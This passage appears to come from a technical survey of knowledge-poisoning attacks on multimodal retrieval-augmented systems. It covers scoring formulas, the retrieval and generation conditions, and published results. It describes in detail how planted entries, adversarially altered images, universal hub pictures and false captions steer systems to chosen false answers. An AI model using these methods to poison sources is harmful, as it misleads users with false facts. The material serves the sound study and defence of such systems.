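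Dates may be off by one year. Numerical answers are scored by relaxed accuracy, which allows 10% either way, so any single value from 9 to 11 cm is correct when the reference is 10 cm. If the system gives a range, the overlap between its range and the accepted one must be at least half of the total span the two ranges cover.

These tolerances limit which planted answers should count as successful attacks. If someone plants the date 1956 for Dominus Flevit and the system repeats it, the answer is correct under InfoSeek's rule because it is within the tolerance of the true date, 1955. A fair test has to use target answers outside the tolerance so that the same answer can't count as both correct and a successful attack.

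The overall InfoSeek score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two splits. If U is the accuracy on unseen questions and V the accuracy on unseen entities, then

$$\text{overall}=\frac{2UV}{U+V}$$

This gives the splits equal weight even though one is much larger. The validation set, which most papers report results on, has 18,656 unseen-question items and 54,964 unseen-entity items.

### Scoring the search

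Researchers also score the retriever separately. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the right article is among the first k results. If dᵢ is the right article for question Qᵢ and Eᵢ the set of k retrieved entries, then over N questions

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(d_i\in E_i)$$

Mensink and colleagues found that Google Lens, a commercial image search, ranked the right article first for 47.4% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and in the top 20 for 65.2%. When they used CLIP to compare photographs with article titles and descriptions, the figures were 3.3% and 16.5%. Because its agent can search repeatedly, *Learning to Search* counts a question as a hit if any of the agent's searches returns the right article.

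Recall@k is a poor way to detect poisoning. If a planted entry ranks first and pushes the true article down to second, Recall@1 falls to zero for that question, but Recall@5 stays the same even though the generator now receives a false entry.

### The best clean scores

The strongest systems here answer roughly half the questions correctly. The table gives percentages from papers published between November 2025 and October 2026.

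| System | Encyclopedic-VQA, single-hop | Encyclopedic-VQA, all | InfoSeek | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compagnoni and colleagues, summary search | 52.5 | – | 49.2 | 2 million pages; 100,000 for InfoSeek |
| Compagnoni and colleagues, standard search | 44.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 2 million pages; 100,000 for InfoSeek |
| Chen and colleagues, agent trained on Encyclopedic-VQA | 46.5 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 100,000 for InfoSeek |
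| Chen and colleagues, agent trained on InfoSeek | 45.1 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 100,000 for InfoSeek |
| Gao and colleagues | 31.3 | 34.8 | 39.1 | Each dataset's Wikipedia collection |

The "summary search" comes from an earlier system called OMGM, which begins by comparing the photograph with article summaries.

InfoSeek's official score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on unseen questions and accuracy on unseen entities. The agent scored 46.5% and 51.0% on these splits, which gives 48.6% rather than the published 49.9%. The published figure matches an average over all the questions, which gives more weight to the larger unseen-entity split. The 49.2% reported by Compagnoni and colleagues does match the harmonic mean, so their system is slightly ahead under the official formula, despite the agent's higher published score.

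The newest paper in the table, by Gao and colleagues, has the lowest scores. Their method requires no training, and they used a weaker image encoder than the other teams. Ning and colleagues reported 37.1% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44.1% on InfoSeek, but the InfoSeek score comes from a sample of 1,000 validation questions. These figures may not be the highest as of late 2026. Members of the team behind the agent had released two more systems by August, and all the generators in the table have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

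Better search would help a lot, though less on InfoSeek. When Compagnoni and colleagues gave their system the correct Wikipedia page, it scored 81.5% on single-hop Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 59.7% on InfoSeek. InfoSeek's demand for exact wording may explain part of the remaining gap. A large share of answers are wrong even without an attack, which complicates every measure of an attack's effect.

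### What an attack adds to the scoring

Under attack, a wrong answer may be the one the attacker wanted or some other mistake, so researchers mark each answer against the target as well as the truth. For question i, let yᵢ be the true answer and Rᵢ the target answer. Let aᵢ be the system's answer with clean sources and bᵢ its answer after poisoning. Write m(a, r) = 1 if the marking rule accepts answer a as equivalent to r, and 0 otherwise. In this notation, the ASR is the average of m(bᵢ, Rᵢ) over the N attacked questions. The other main measures are

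$$\begin{aligned}
\text{clean accuracy}&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m(a_i,y_i)\\
\text{poisoned accuracy}&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m(b_i,y_i)\\
\text{relative drop}&=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{poisoned accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}
\end{aligned}$$

Attacks that only try to make answers useless have no target, so for them the fall in accuracy is the main result.

None of these measures follows individual questions from one run to the next. To see how often the attack replaced a correct answer with the target, researchers need to compare the two runs question by question:

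$$\text{share of right answers turned}=\frac{\sum_i m(a_i,y_i)\,m(b_i,R_i)}{\sum_i m(a_i,y_i)}$$

Two further measures concern the search. Let Γᵢ be the entries planted for question i, and let Eᵢ now be the k entries that the retriever returns from the poisoned base. The poison retrieval rate is the share of questions for which at least one planted entry gets through, and the precision of poisoned entries is the average share of the top-k that they occupy:

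$$\text{poison retrieval rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(E_i\cap\Gamma_i\neq\varnothing),\qquad
\text{precision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|E_i\cap\Gamma_i|}{k}$$

Precision is easy to misread because its maximum depends on how many entries the attacker plants. With one planted entry per question and k = 5, precision can't exceed 20%, even if that entry is retrieved for every question. An attacker who plants five entries per question could also score 20% if they fill the top five for one question in five and are never retrieved for the others. The poison retrieval rate would be 100% for the first attack and 20% for the second.

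### Two hundred questions

Suppose a system answers 120 of 200 questions correctly with clean sources. After poisoning, it answers 70 correctly, gives the target answer to 90 and gets 40 wrong in some other way. It had answered 45 of those 90 correctly before poisoning.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Poisoned accuracy | 70 / 200 | 35% |
| ASR | 90 / 200 | 45% |
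| Relative drop | (60 − 35) / 60 | 41.7% |
| Right answers turned to the target | 45 / 120 | 37.5% |

Clean accuracy of 60% doesn't distinguish answers the system read in the retrieved entries from any it already knew, and a false entry could affect those two groups very differently. It also doesn't show what the 80 wrong answers were. If the attacker chose a plausible falsehood as the target answer, the system may have sometimes given it without any poisoning, so a careful test would count target answers in the clean run too.

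Poisoned accuracy of 35% combines the 90 answers the attacker wanted with the 40 other mistakes. For someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible, a false "yes" and a garbled reply are very different failures. The figure is also a net result. The totals are compatible with anywhere from 35 to 70 of the original 120 correct answers surviving, because the system may have got some questions right for the first time in the second run. If it didn't, the results look like this:

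| With clean sources | Right after poisoning | Target answer | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (120) | 70 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong (80) | 0 | 45 | 35 |

The ASR of 45% combines two groups of questions. The attack succeeded on 56.3% of the questions the system had got wrong with clean sources and 37.5% of those it had got right, so half of the target answers replaced answers that were already wrong. A paper that attacked only the 120 questions with correct clean answers would report an ASR of 37.5% for the same behaviour. Either set of questions is a valid choice, because replacing a mistake with a chosen falsehood can still do harm but doesn't lower accuracy.

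The relative drop of 41.7% does not show the starting accuracy. A system that fell from 12% to 7% would have the same relative drop, but would lose only five correct answers per hundred questions instead of 25. The figure of 37.5% for right answers turned to the target leaves out the five right answers in the table above that became wrong in another way, as well as all 80 questions that were answered wrong to begin with.

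Retrieval figures help to locate the cause. Suppose that a planted entry reached the top-k for 150 of the 200 questions, and that 87 of the 90 target answers came from those 150. The poison retrieval rate is 75%. The system gave the target answer to 58% of the questions for which it had retrieved poison and to 6% of the others, which together give the overall rate:

$$0.75\times0.58+0.25\times0.06=0.45$$

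The 75% corresponds to the retrieval condition and the 58% to the generation condition. An attack success rate (ASR) of 45% could equally come from a system that retrieves poisoned entries half the time and then bases its answer on them in nine cases out of ten. A developer would want to fix different parts of those two systems. The 6% must come from something other than the entries planted for those questions, most likely ordinary error.

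These percentages cover only the attacked questions. If the 200 questions were part of the full Encyclopedic-VQA test set of 5,750 and nothing else changed, the net loss of 50 correct answers would lower overall accuracy by less than one point, so an operator who watched only the overall score could easily miss the attack. Testing the other 5,550 questions would show whether the planted entries had affected them.

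### Scoring a defence

A low ASR is easy to achieve by giving up on answering. A system that declined every question would have an ASR of zero, and so would one that never searched, apart from the times it happened to produce the target by itself. Researchers therefore also need to run a defended system on the clean knowledge base, where any filter can only remove true entries. Clean retention compares the results:

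$$\text{clean retention}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy with the defence}}{\text{clean accuracy without it}}$$

Suppose a defence cuts the ASR in the example from 45% to 10% and raises poisoned accuracy from 35% to 48%, but lowers clean accuracy from 60% to 54%. Clean retention is then 90%. The defended system's relative drop is 11.1% when measured from its own clean accuracy of 54%, and 20% when measured from the original 60%. The 11.1% figure measures the effect the attack still has with the defence in place, while the 20% figure also includes the six points by which the defence reduces accuracy even when no source is poisoned.

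## How can a few false entries take over the answer to a chosen question?

An attacker who wants one particular false answer must get the planted entries retrieved and then get the generator to give that answer. Zou and colleagues worked out both conditions for text. In 2025, *Poisoned-MRAG* and the attack by Yu and colleagues extended them to systems that start from a photograph. Each attack planted five entries per question and produced the target answer for most of the questions tested.

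### The two conditions as inequalities

The retrieval condition depends on how the planted entries score against the clean ones. Rank the clean entries by their score for the question, d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …, and the N planted entries in the same way, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …. Leaving ties aside, at least j planted entries reach the top-k exactly when

$$p_j>d_{k-j+1},\qquad 1\le j\le\min(N,k)$$

If the system retrieves the k highest-scoring entries, an attacker can get one planted entry retrieved by making it score higher than the k-th best clean entry. To fill all k places, the attacker needs k planted entries that each score higher than the best clean one. Suppose the system retrieves three entries, the best clean scores are 0.96, 0.91 and 0.86, and the best planted scores are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93. The top three scores are then 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, so the generator receives two false entries and one true one.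 The third planted entry is left out because its score is below 0.96.

The generation condition concerns what the generator does with a planted entry e. Write π(a | Q, C) for the probability that it answers a to the question Q after reading the set of entries C. With the target answer R, the condition is

$$\pi(R\mid Q,\{e\})>\pi(a\mid Q,\{e\})\quad\text{for every other answer }a$$

Here the generator reads only the planted entry. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. In an actual attack, the generator reads all of the top-k retrieved entries, so true entries may counteract the false one.

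They also tested texts built to meet only one condition. The full text is the question followed by a short false passage, and the two variants are the question alone and the passage alone. For each question, they planted five texts in a system that retrieves five. The table gives the share of retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the ASR, for three sets of questions. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article, and MS-MARCO's come from web searches.

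| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and false passage | 96%, ASR 97% | 100%, ASR 99% | 89%, ASR 91% |
| Question only | 100%, ASR 3% | 100%, ASR 6% | 100%, ASR 2% |
| False passage only | 48%, ASR 69% | 99%, ASR 100% | 36%, ASR 57% |

Injected texts containing only the question filled every retrieval slot but almost never produced the target answer. The false passage alone produced it much more often, even where it filled fewer than half the slots, because one or two false texts among five are often enough. On HotpotQA, the passage alone worked as well as the question and passage together, presumably because the passages there already closely resembled the questions. A poisoned text therefore doesn't always need a separate part to get it retrieved.

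Clean texts in the top-k weaken the attack. When exactly one of the five retrieved texts was false, the generator gave the target answer for 48% of the Natural Questions items. This rose to 84% with three false texts and 100% with five. In one failed attack, a planted text credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, but a clean text retrieved with it named William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

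Some planted texts failed even when no true entries were retrieved with them. A model-written text meant to rename the acetate ion also included the fact that it is usually called the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave that correct name. An attacker can avoid this failure by checking the text before planting it, but has no control over the true entries that the retriever will return. The surest way to deal with those entries is to push them out of the top-k.

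### Planting the user's own photograph

*Poisoned-MRAG* attacks the retriever of Wei and colleagues, which compares the query's image and text with those of each entry and adds up the similarities. The tests use 50 questions from InfoSeek, with a knowledge base of 481,782 image-text pairs, and 50 from OVEN, a related dataset of questions about which Wikipedia subject a picture shows. For each question, the system returns three entries and the attacker plants five.

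In the first variant of the attack, called dirty-label, the planted entry contains the same photograph that the user will submit, paired with a false text. This gives it the highest possible image similarity. The invented scores for the Dominus Flevit example show how much that helps. The real article had similarities of 0.96 between photo and image, 0.70 between question and text, and 0.30 for each of the two cross-comparisons, which sum to 2.26. If the planted entry has the same cross-comparisons, it beats the real article when

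$$1.00+t+0.30+0.30>2.26,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t>0.66$$

where t is the similarity between the question and the planted text. The false text can match the question slightly less well than the true one and still win.

In the second variant, called clean-label, the attacker takes a picture that fits the false text and alters it subtly, so that its embedding moves towards that of the user's photograph while a person still sees the original subject. This is harder because the altered picture's embedding can approach the photograph's but will rarely match it exactly.

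With the copied photograph, average accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 94% to 2% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 98%, so practically every answer was either the true one or the attacker's. With the altered picture, accuracy fell to 6%, the ASR was 90%, and about 4% of answers were wrong in some other way. Disguising the image therefore lowered the ASR by eight points.

The attacker plants five entries, but the generator receives only three. By the retrieval inequality, if three planted entries beat the best clean entry, no clean entry reaches the generator, even if the other two fail. The generator's only other sources are its parametric knowledge and the photograph, which seldom shows who designed a building or when it opened.

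The clean accuracy of 94% is far above what systems normally score on InfoSeek. With nothing planted, the retriever returned the right entry for all 50 chosen questions. Wei and colleagues found that the same retriever, searching InfoSeek's own entries, had the right pair among its first five results for only 48.9% of the dataset's questions. The test therefore covers questions for which the system already retrieved the right entry. It is good evidence that planted entries can displace a true one, but accuracy could not fall by about 90 points on the whole dataset, where far fewer answers are right at the start.

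The disguise matters more when the picture can reveal that the text is wrong. If the question is which bird a photograph shows, a picture of a heron with a text about storks looks wrong to anyone who knows birds. But a genuine photograph of the church Dominus Flevit beside the wrong architect's name looks normal, because a picture of a church doesn't show who designed it. Many InfoSeek questions also ask for facts that a picture can't show. For those, an attacker would gain little from the second variant and could use the first, which is simpler and more effective.

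The photograph is harder to obtain. *Poisoned-MRAG* assumes that the attacker knows the query in advance, including its image. That is plausible if users tend to submit the same widely shared picture, such as a product photo or a news image, but much less so if they are tourists who each take their own photograph of a church. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise criticizes most earlier attacks on systems that combine images and text for fitting their entries to a future query that a real attacker would not have.

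### Planting entries for a class of photographs

Yu and colleagues remove part of that assumption by targeting a class of images. Their attacker sorts sample pictures of the class into groups by similarity and uses the centre of each group as a stand-in for the user's photograph. To make the planted pictures, the attacker takes images of something else and adds faint noise that moves their embeddings towards those centres. The attacker still has to know the question, because the false text is tailored to it.

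Their target is a pipeline like EchoSight, the system of Yan and Xie, where an entry has to get past both the picture search and the reranker. This turns the retrieval condition into two inequalities. Let v(e) be the image similarity of a planted entry e, and v₍k₁₎ that of the k₁-th best clean entry, where k₁ is the length of the shortlist. Let S be the score that the reranker gives to a section of text. At least one planted entry must then satisfy

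$$v(e)>v_{(k_1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S(e)>S(t)\ \text{ for every clean section }t\text{ on the shortlist}$$

The attacker uses the altered picture to satisfy the first inequality. To satisfy the second, the attacker has a model write a text of about 50 words, then revises it until it both scores well with the reranker and makes a test model give the target answer. Each text took fewer than three requests to a model on average.

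In one of their examples, the question is who developed the aircraft in a photograph. The correct answer is Boeing, but according to the planted text, the aircraft shown is the C919, developed by the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China. That company does make the C919, so if the planted picture shows one, the entry contains no false statement and fact-checking would not catch it. The error arises only when the noise in the picture leads the system to retrieve the entry for a photograph of a Boeing.

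Yu and colleagues ran ten rounds of tests on each of two datasets, Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, with 200 questions per round and target answers they wrote by hand. The knowledge bases held two million entries for Encyclopedic-VQA and 100,000 for InfoSeek. They planted five entries per question and, by default, set the picture search to return five. The results below include older attacks for comparison. "Planted share" is the average share of selected texts that were planted.

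| Attack | Encyclopedic-VQA: ASR | Planted share | InfoSeek: ASR | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 87% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| The same, on a system with no reranker | 83% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Zou and colleagues, text only | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Planted pictures and texts in separate entries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted instruction | 63% | – | 46% | – |

With clean sources, Yan and Xie's system answered 41.8% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 31.3% of InfoSeek questions correctly. Under attack, a system built from the same parts gave the attacker's answer at least twice as often as Yan and Xie's system gave the correct one. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different shortlists and marking rules. Still, the attacker probably has the easier job, because a real article covers many topics and has whatever picture its editors chose, while the attacker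 makes a picture and a text for a single query.

The planted share is close to the ASR in every row for Yu and colleagues' attack. This suggests that the generator nearly always gave the target answer once it received a planted text, and that most failures happened in the search. An average share doesn't prove this, however, because it doesn't show how often a planted text came first.

Like Zou and colleagues, Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response, so a response that denies the target answer can count as a success. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber did so in this one. When Zou and colleagues checked the answers by hand, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97%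 to 98% for Google's PaLM 2. These changes are small, and such miscounts are probably even rarer in Yu and colleagues' tests because the answers are short.

### Why false text alone failed

The image search excluded nearly all of Zou and colleagues' texts because the texts had no matching image. The attack succeeded only 2% and 1% of the time, which Yu and colleagues round down to a complete failure elsewhere in their paper. Those few successes may have been ordinary wrong answers that happened to match the target.

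Text-only poisoning also had close to zero success in the tests of *Poisoned-MRAG*. This is less obvious, since the retriever does read the text, but an entry without an image loses two of the four similarities that make up the score. In the church example, a text that repeats the question word for word would score 1.00 for matching the question and perhaps 0.30 for matching the photograph, a total of 1.30. The real article scores 2.26 and even the article on a different church scores 2.01, so no improvement to the wording could close the gap.

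Pictures need text just as much, which is why Yu and colleagues had no success when they put the two in separate entries. An attacker therefore has to put the picture and the text in the same entry, which is harder where a moderator reviews images than where anyone can upload both.

The planted instruction, which tells the model which answer to give, reached 63% and 46%. Yu and colleagues report no retrieval figure for it and don't explain how an instruction with no matching picture could pass the picture search. The result may show that their generators follow instructions in their input text, but it is weak evidence that this attack would work from inside a knowledge base.

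### Why the reranker did not help

In tests by Yu and colleagues, adding the reranker gave no protection. The attack success rate stayed at 83% on InfoSeek and rose from 83% to 87% on Encyclopedic-VQA. They had expected the reranker to help because it gives the system a second chance to rank a false entry lower.

The reranker ranks a planted 50-word text highly because it deals only with the question, whereas the true answer may be one sentence in a long section about a building's history. The attacker also had full access to this reranker and fitted the text to it, so these tests don't show how well the texts would work against a reranker the attacker had never seen.

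Another, simpler reason is that with five planted entries and a shortlist of five, the picture search often left the reranker few true sections to promote. A longer shortlist tests the reranker more fairly. It makes the first inequality easier for the attacker to satisfy, because the k₁-th best clean picture is a weaker match, but it makes the second harder, because more true sections compete. Yu and colleagues varied the shortlist length with two image encoders, probably on InfoSeek, since the starting figure for EVA-CLIP matches their InfoSeek result.

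| Image encoder | 5 entries | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 83% | 78% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 85% | 85% | 69% | 68% | 65% |

The ASR fell by about 20 points and then leveled off. At 15 or 20 entries, the shortlist probably already included most of the true articles that could outrank the planted text, and later entries had pictures too different from the photograph to matter. Yan and Xie use a shortlist of 20 for their main results, so 65% is a fairer estimate for their system than the headline 83%. That is still high for an attacker who adds five entries to a knowledge base of 100,000.

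An image encoder that is better at recognising genuine pictures is not necessarily better at rejecting pictures altered for an attack. In Yan and Xie's tests on Encyclopedic-VQA, EVA-CLIP put the right article among the first 20 results for 48.8% of questions, compared with 32.2% for OpenAI's CLIP. Yet with a shortlist of five, the attack success rate (ASR) against the two encoders differed by only two percentage points.

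Yu and colleagues also varied the number of sections the reranker returns from one to 20, and the ASR did not change. Their system passes only the highest-ranked section to the generator, however many the reranker returns. The generator therefore never had a true section to compare with the false one, so the result does not show that a generator ignores true text when it also has false text. The results of Zou and colleagues for one to five false texts are more direct evidence on this question, and there the clean texts clearly helped.

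With Yu and colleagues' default shortlist of five, the attack success rate rose as they planted more entries and levelled off at five. Five therefore suits that shortlist, and an attacker facing a longer one might want more. Zhang and colleagues build on the same two conditions with a single planted entry, so five isn't a minimum for attacks in general.

Other systems that check for relevance have also been vulnerable. Zou and colleagues attacked two text-only designs: CRAG, which grades each retrieved passage before using it, and Self-RAG, whose model decides when to use what it has retrieved and reviews its own output. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 78% with CRAG and 77% with Self-RAG. Most of the false passages still worked because they were relevant to the questions.

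### How far the results depend on the models

The victim models are old by late 2026 standards. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025. Yu and colleagues used two small open models from the same period, Mistral-7B for Encyclopedic-VQA and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 for InfoSeek. A newer generator would change only the generation condition. The planted entries would reach the top-k as often as before unless the operator also replaced the retriever.

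How much a better generator would help depends on which questions it can already answer correctly without retrieval. A question about a famous aircraft is more likely to be one of these than a question about a small church. Neither attack study measured how often the planted entries overrode a fact that the model could have supplied unaided. Liang and colleagues later did so by first asking each question without retrieved evidence, then measuring the attack's effect separately for questions the model could and could not answer.

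The system's design also matters. The generator in Yu and colleagues' pipeline does not receive the photograph, so even a far more capable model could not detect that the user had photographed a Boeing and not a C919.

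## Can one entry mislead on many questions, and can a false caption be enough?

An attacker interested in one church can easily plant five entries per question, but doing so for thousands of questions takes a lot of work. Planting a single entry that the retriever returns for many questions takes less. How many questions it affects depends on how widely people's queries are spread in the embedding space and on how many genuine entries lie among them.

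### An entry in the middle of a class

Suppose each embedding is an arrow of length one in a plane. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the higher their cosine similarity. Five visitors photograph Dominus Flevit from different sides, and the encoder places their photographs at 30°, 38°, 46°, 54° and 62°. The real article's picture is at 28°. An attacker plants a picture at 46°, the centre of the group.

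| Visitor's photograph | Similarity to the real article's picture (28°) | Similarity to the planted picture (46°) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| 38° | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 46° | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| 54° | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| 62° | 0.829 | 0.961 |

The planted picture ranks first for four of the five photographs. The attacker can estimate where the centre lies using only other pictures of the church.

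On average, the centre is the best place for a planted entry. Let q₁ to q_n be the embeddings of the photographs and u that of the planted picture, all of length one. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\cdot q_i=u\cdot\bar q,\qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

This average is highest when u points in the same direction as q̄, where it equals the length of q̄. That length measures how tightly the photographs cluster. It is 0.98 for the five visitors' photographs and zero for four photographs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so no single entry can be close to all four.

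A high average isn't enough, though, because the planted picture has to outrank the genuine ones for each photograph separately. If the knowledge base also held genuine pictures of the church at 42°, 50° and 58°, the planted one would come first only for the photograph at 46°. The easiest class to take over should therefore be one whose photographs look alike and that has few pictures in the knowledge base, such as a little-known church. Churches in general should be harder, because an encyclopedia has pictures of many of them.

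Zhang and colleagues showed that a single poisoned entry can be enough to mislead a model on a class of queries. They report that their attack, PoisonedEye, was highly effective across several query datasets, retrievers and VLMs.

An entry retrieved for many photographs may still mislead on only a few questions. If its text names the wrong architect for a church, it can mislead every visitor who asks about the architect, but it contains no false answer for someone who asks when the church opened. The attacker could put several falsehoods in one text, but the text might then match each question less closely.

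Users also word the same question differently. In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Cina and colleagues fitted one image to many rewordings of the same query so that a text-to-image search would return that image however the user phrased it. They tested the method on Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two collections of captioned photographs.

### An entry for every question

In some systems, a single entry can be close to typed questions on all topics, even though such varied queries would be expected to point in too many directions for that. This is possible because of the modality gap. Encoders such as CLIP tend to place text in one region of the embedding space and images in another, so even the best image for a question is some distance from it.

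Suppose three typed questions lie at 70°, 80° and 90° in the plane, and all the genuine pictures lie between 0° and 10°. The best genuine picture then scores similarities of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.17. If an attacker alters a picture so that its embedding lies at 80°, it scores 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, and ranks first for all three questions. All three questions have the same best genuine picture in this example, although with hundreds of dimensions each can have its own best match on the far side of the gap. If the encoder had no gap and placed a genuine picture within one degree of each question, the altered picture could rank first only for the question at 80°.

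A hub is an item that is retrieved for many different queries. Some hubs arise by accident, but an attacker can also create one deliberately. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), one altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions used as queries, while the most common accidental hub ranked first for only 102. The researchers made the image using just 100 random queries, so an attacker doesn't need to know most of what people will ask.

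In the global version of MM-PoisonRAG, an attack by Ha and colleagues, one irrelevant entry reduced accuracy to 0%. If the entry had only distracted the model, it would probably still have answered a few questions correctly from its training, so the zero suggests that the entry also steered the generator. This is a worst case, however, because the attacker had the test questions in advance.

Ha and colleagues' local attack, which is designed to elicit a chosen answer to one question, succeeded on up to 56% of MultimodalQA questions, even when the attacker had restricted access. The same entries worked with four different retrievers.

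Ha and colleagues tested on MultimodalQA and WebQA, where the questions come without a photograph, not on Encyclopedic-VQA or InfoSeek. This matters most for the global attack, because a system such as EchoSight compares a photograph with other pictures. It therefore has no gap between text and images to exploit, and a photograph of a well-documented building will usually closely match a genuine picture. *Adversarial Hubness* also includes an attack on an image-to-image search system built by Pinecone, a database company, but its count of 21,000 comes from text queries.

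### How the encoder limits the reach of one page

Some companies search their documents as images of pages, which preserves charts and layout. The user types a question, and the retriever compares it directly with the page images. *One Pic is All it Takes* tests what an attacker can do to such a system by planting one altered page. The main dataset has 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence. The paper's universal attack uses a single page to target every question. The researchers used 80 of the questions to make that page and kept the other 20 for testing.

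The experiments used three encoders: CLIP and two newer ones trained for document search, ColPali and GME. They compared an attacker who has the models' weights with one who only asks GPT-4o to produce a suitable page. The table gives the share of targeted questions for which the planted page ranked first.

| Questions targeted | Attacker's means | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Model weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
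| Five related | Model weights | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| All | Model weights | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One | GPT-4o only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five related | GPT-4o only | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All | GPT-4o only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first and fourth rows each cover a single question, so the 100% figures mean only that the attack worked once with each encoder. Still, the geometry of the embeddings predicts the decline from one question to all of them. The researchers found a clear modality gap in CLIP but hardly any in ColPali and GME, and they suggest that this is why a universal page was so hard to make for the newer encoders. ColPali's method of comparison also makes the attack harder. It stores many embeddings per page, matches each part of the question with the most similar part of the page, and adds up the results, so a planted page has to match every part of every question well.

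CLIP was also the least accurate of the three retrievers before the attack. It ranked a relevant page first for 21% of questions, compared with 58% for GME and 66% for ColPali. An operator would therefore have good reason to replace CLIP, the system that the universal page defeated completely, anyway.

Ranking first for several questions did not guarantee that the generator would give the attacker's answer. With ColPali, the page aimed at five related questions ranked first for all of them, but the generator's replies had an average similarity of 0.10 to the target answer, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In another test, the researchers tried to make one page carry a different false answer to each of two questions. The page ranked first for both with CLIP and ColPali but for only one with GME.

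The universal page also reached the top five with the newer encoders, for between 25% and 35% of questions with GME and 10% with ColPali. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) made a single altered page that reached the top ten for 26.4% of queries with ColPali and 41.9% with DSE, another page encoder. Their ColPali figure may be higher partly because they counted the top ten results rather than the top five. A system that passes only the first page to the generator would be much safer from these attacks than one that passes ten.

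An attacker without the system's weights could try to make the page with a different model. This did not work in *One Pic is All it Takes*, where a page altered for one encoder had no effect on another, even when it targeted a single question. However, the page that GPT-4o wrote for one question ranked first with all three encoders, presumably because any competent encoder will match a question to a page that discusses it. Ha and colleagues' local entries may have transferred for a similar reason, since they also match their questions in subject. The fine pixel adjustments that a universal attack relies on depend much more on the particular encoder.

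These tests do not cover encyclopedic questions about photographs either. They are most relevant to systems that compare typed questions directly with images.

### A true picture with a false caption

Noise in a picture leaves traces that an image check might find. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) presents MM-MEPA, an attack that avoids this by changing only the metadata stored with the picture, such as its caption, tags or description. The attack suits news archives and shopping sites, where the operator may control the images but let many people write the text. The attacker knows neither the retriever nor the generator.

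The retriever they attack compares a typed question with both parts of an entry. If v is the question's similarity to the picture and t its similarity to the caption, the entry's score is

$$\alpha v+(1-\alpha)t,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

where α is the weight given to the picture. Let v* and t* be the similarities of the real entry. As long as α is below 1, the planted entry outranks the real one when

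$$t>t^{*}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(v^{*}-v)$$

If the planted entry uses the same picture as the real one, v equals v* and the false caption only has to match the question better than the true caption. This is often easy because the attacker writes the false caption to answer the question, while editors write captions to describe pictures. The false caption must also fit the picture reasonably well so that a check for mismatched pairs doesn't expose it.

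Without a suitable picture, the caption must score high enough to offset the picture's lower similarity. Suppose t* is 0.70 and the planted picture scores 0.25 less than the real one. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the caption needs a similarity above 0.95. With α = 0.8, it would need more than 1.70, which is impossible because similarity can't exceed 1. When α is 1, the retriever ignores captions. This is why false text alone failed in the photograph search that Yu and colleagues attacked, but a false caption can succeed here.

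However, Yu and colleagues tested new texts that had no matching picture. An attacker who can edit the text of an existing entry is in a stronger position, because the entry keeps its genuine picture. A search that looks only at pictures would return the entry as before, but with the false text attached. The threat model in *Hidden in the Metadata* allows such edits, but the experiments only add a false caption alongside the true entry.

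Reusing a genuine picture should also work against Wei and colleagues' retriever. In the invented figures for Dominus Flevit, a false text planted with the user's own photograph needed a similarity to the question above 0.66. With a picture copied from the real article, the threshold would rise to 0.70 if the other similarities stayed the same. Having the user's photograph therefore helps the attacker very little in this example, and anyone can copy the article's picture.

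Edemacu and Shokri planted one false caption for each of 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, the same questions Ha and colleagues used. The system passed one entry to the generator, either BLIP-2 or LLaVA, on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA.

| Dataset and retriever | Right entry retrieved before the attack | False caption retrieved | ASR, BLIP-2 | ASR, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
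| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
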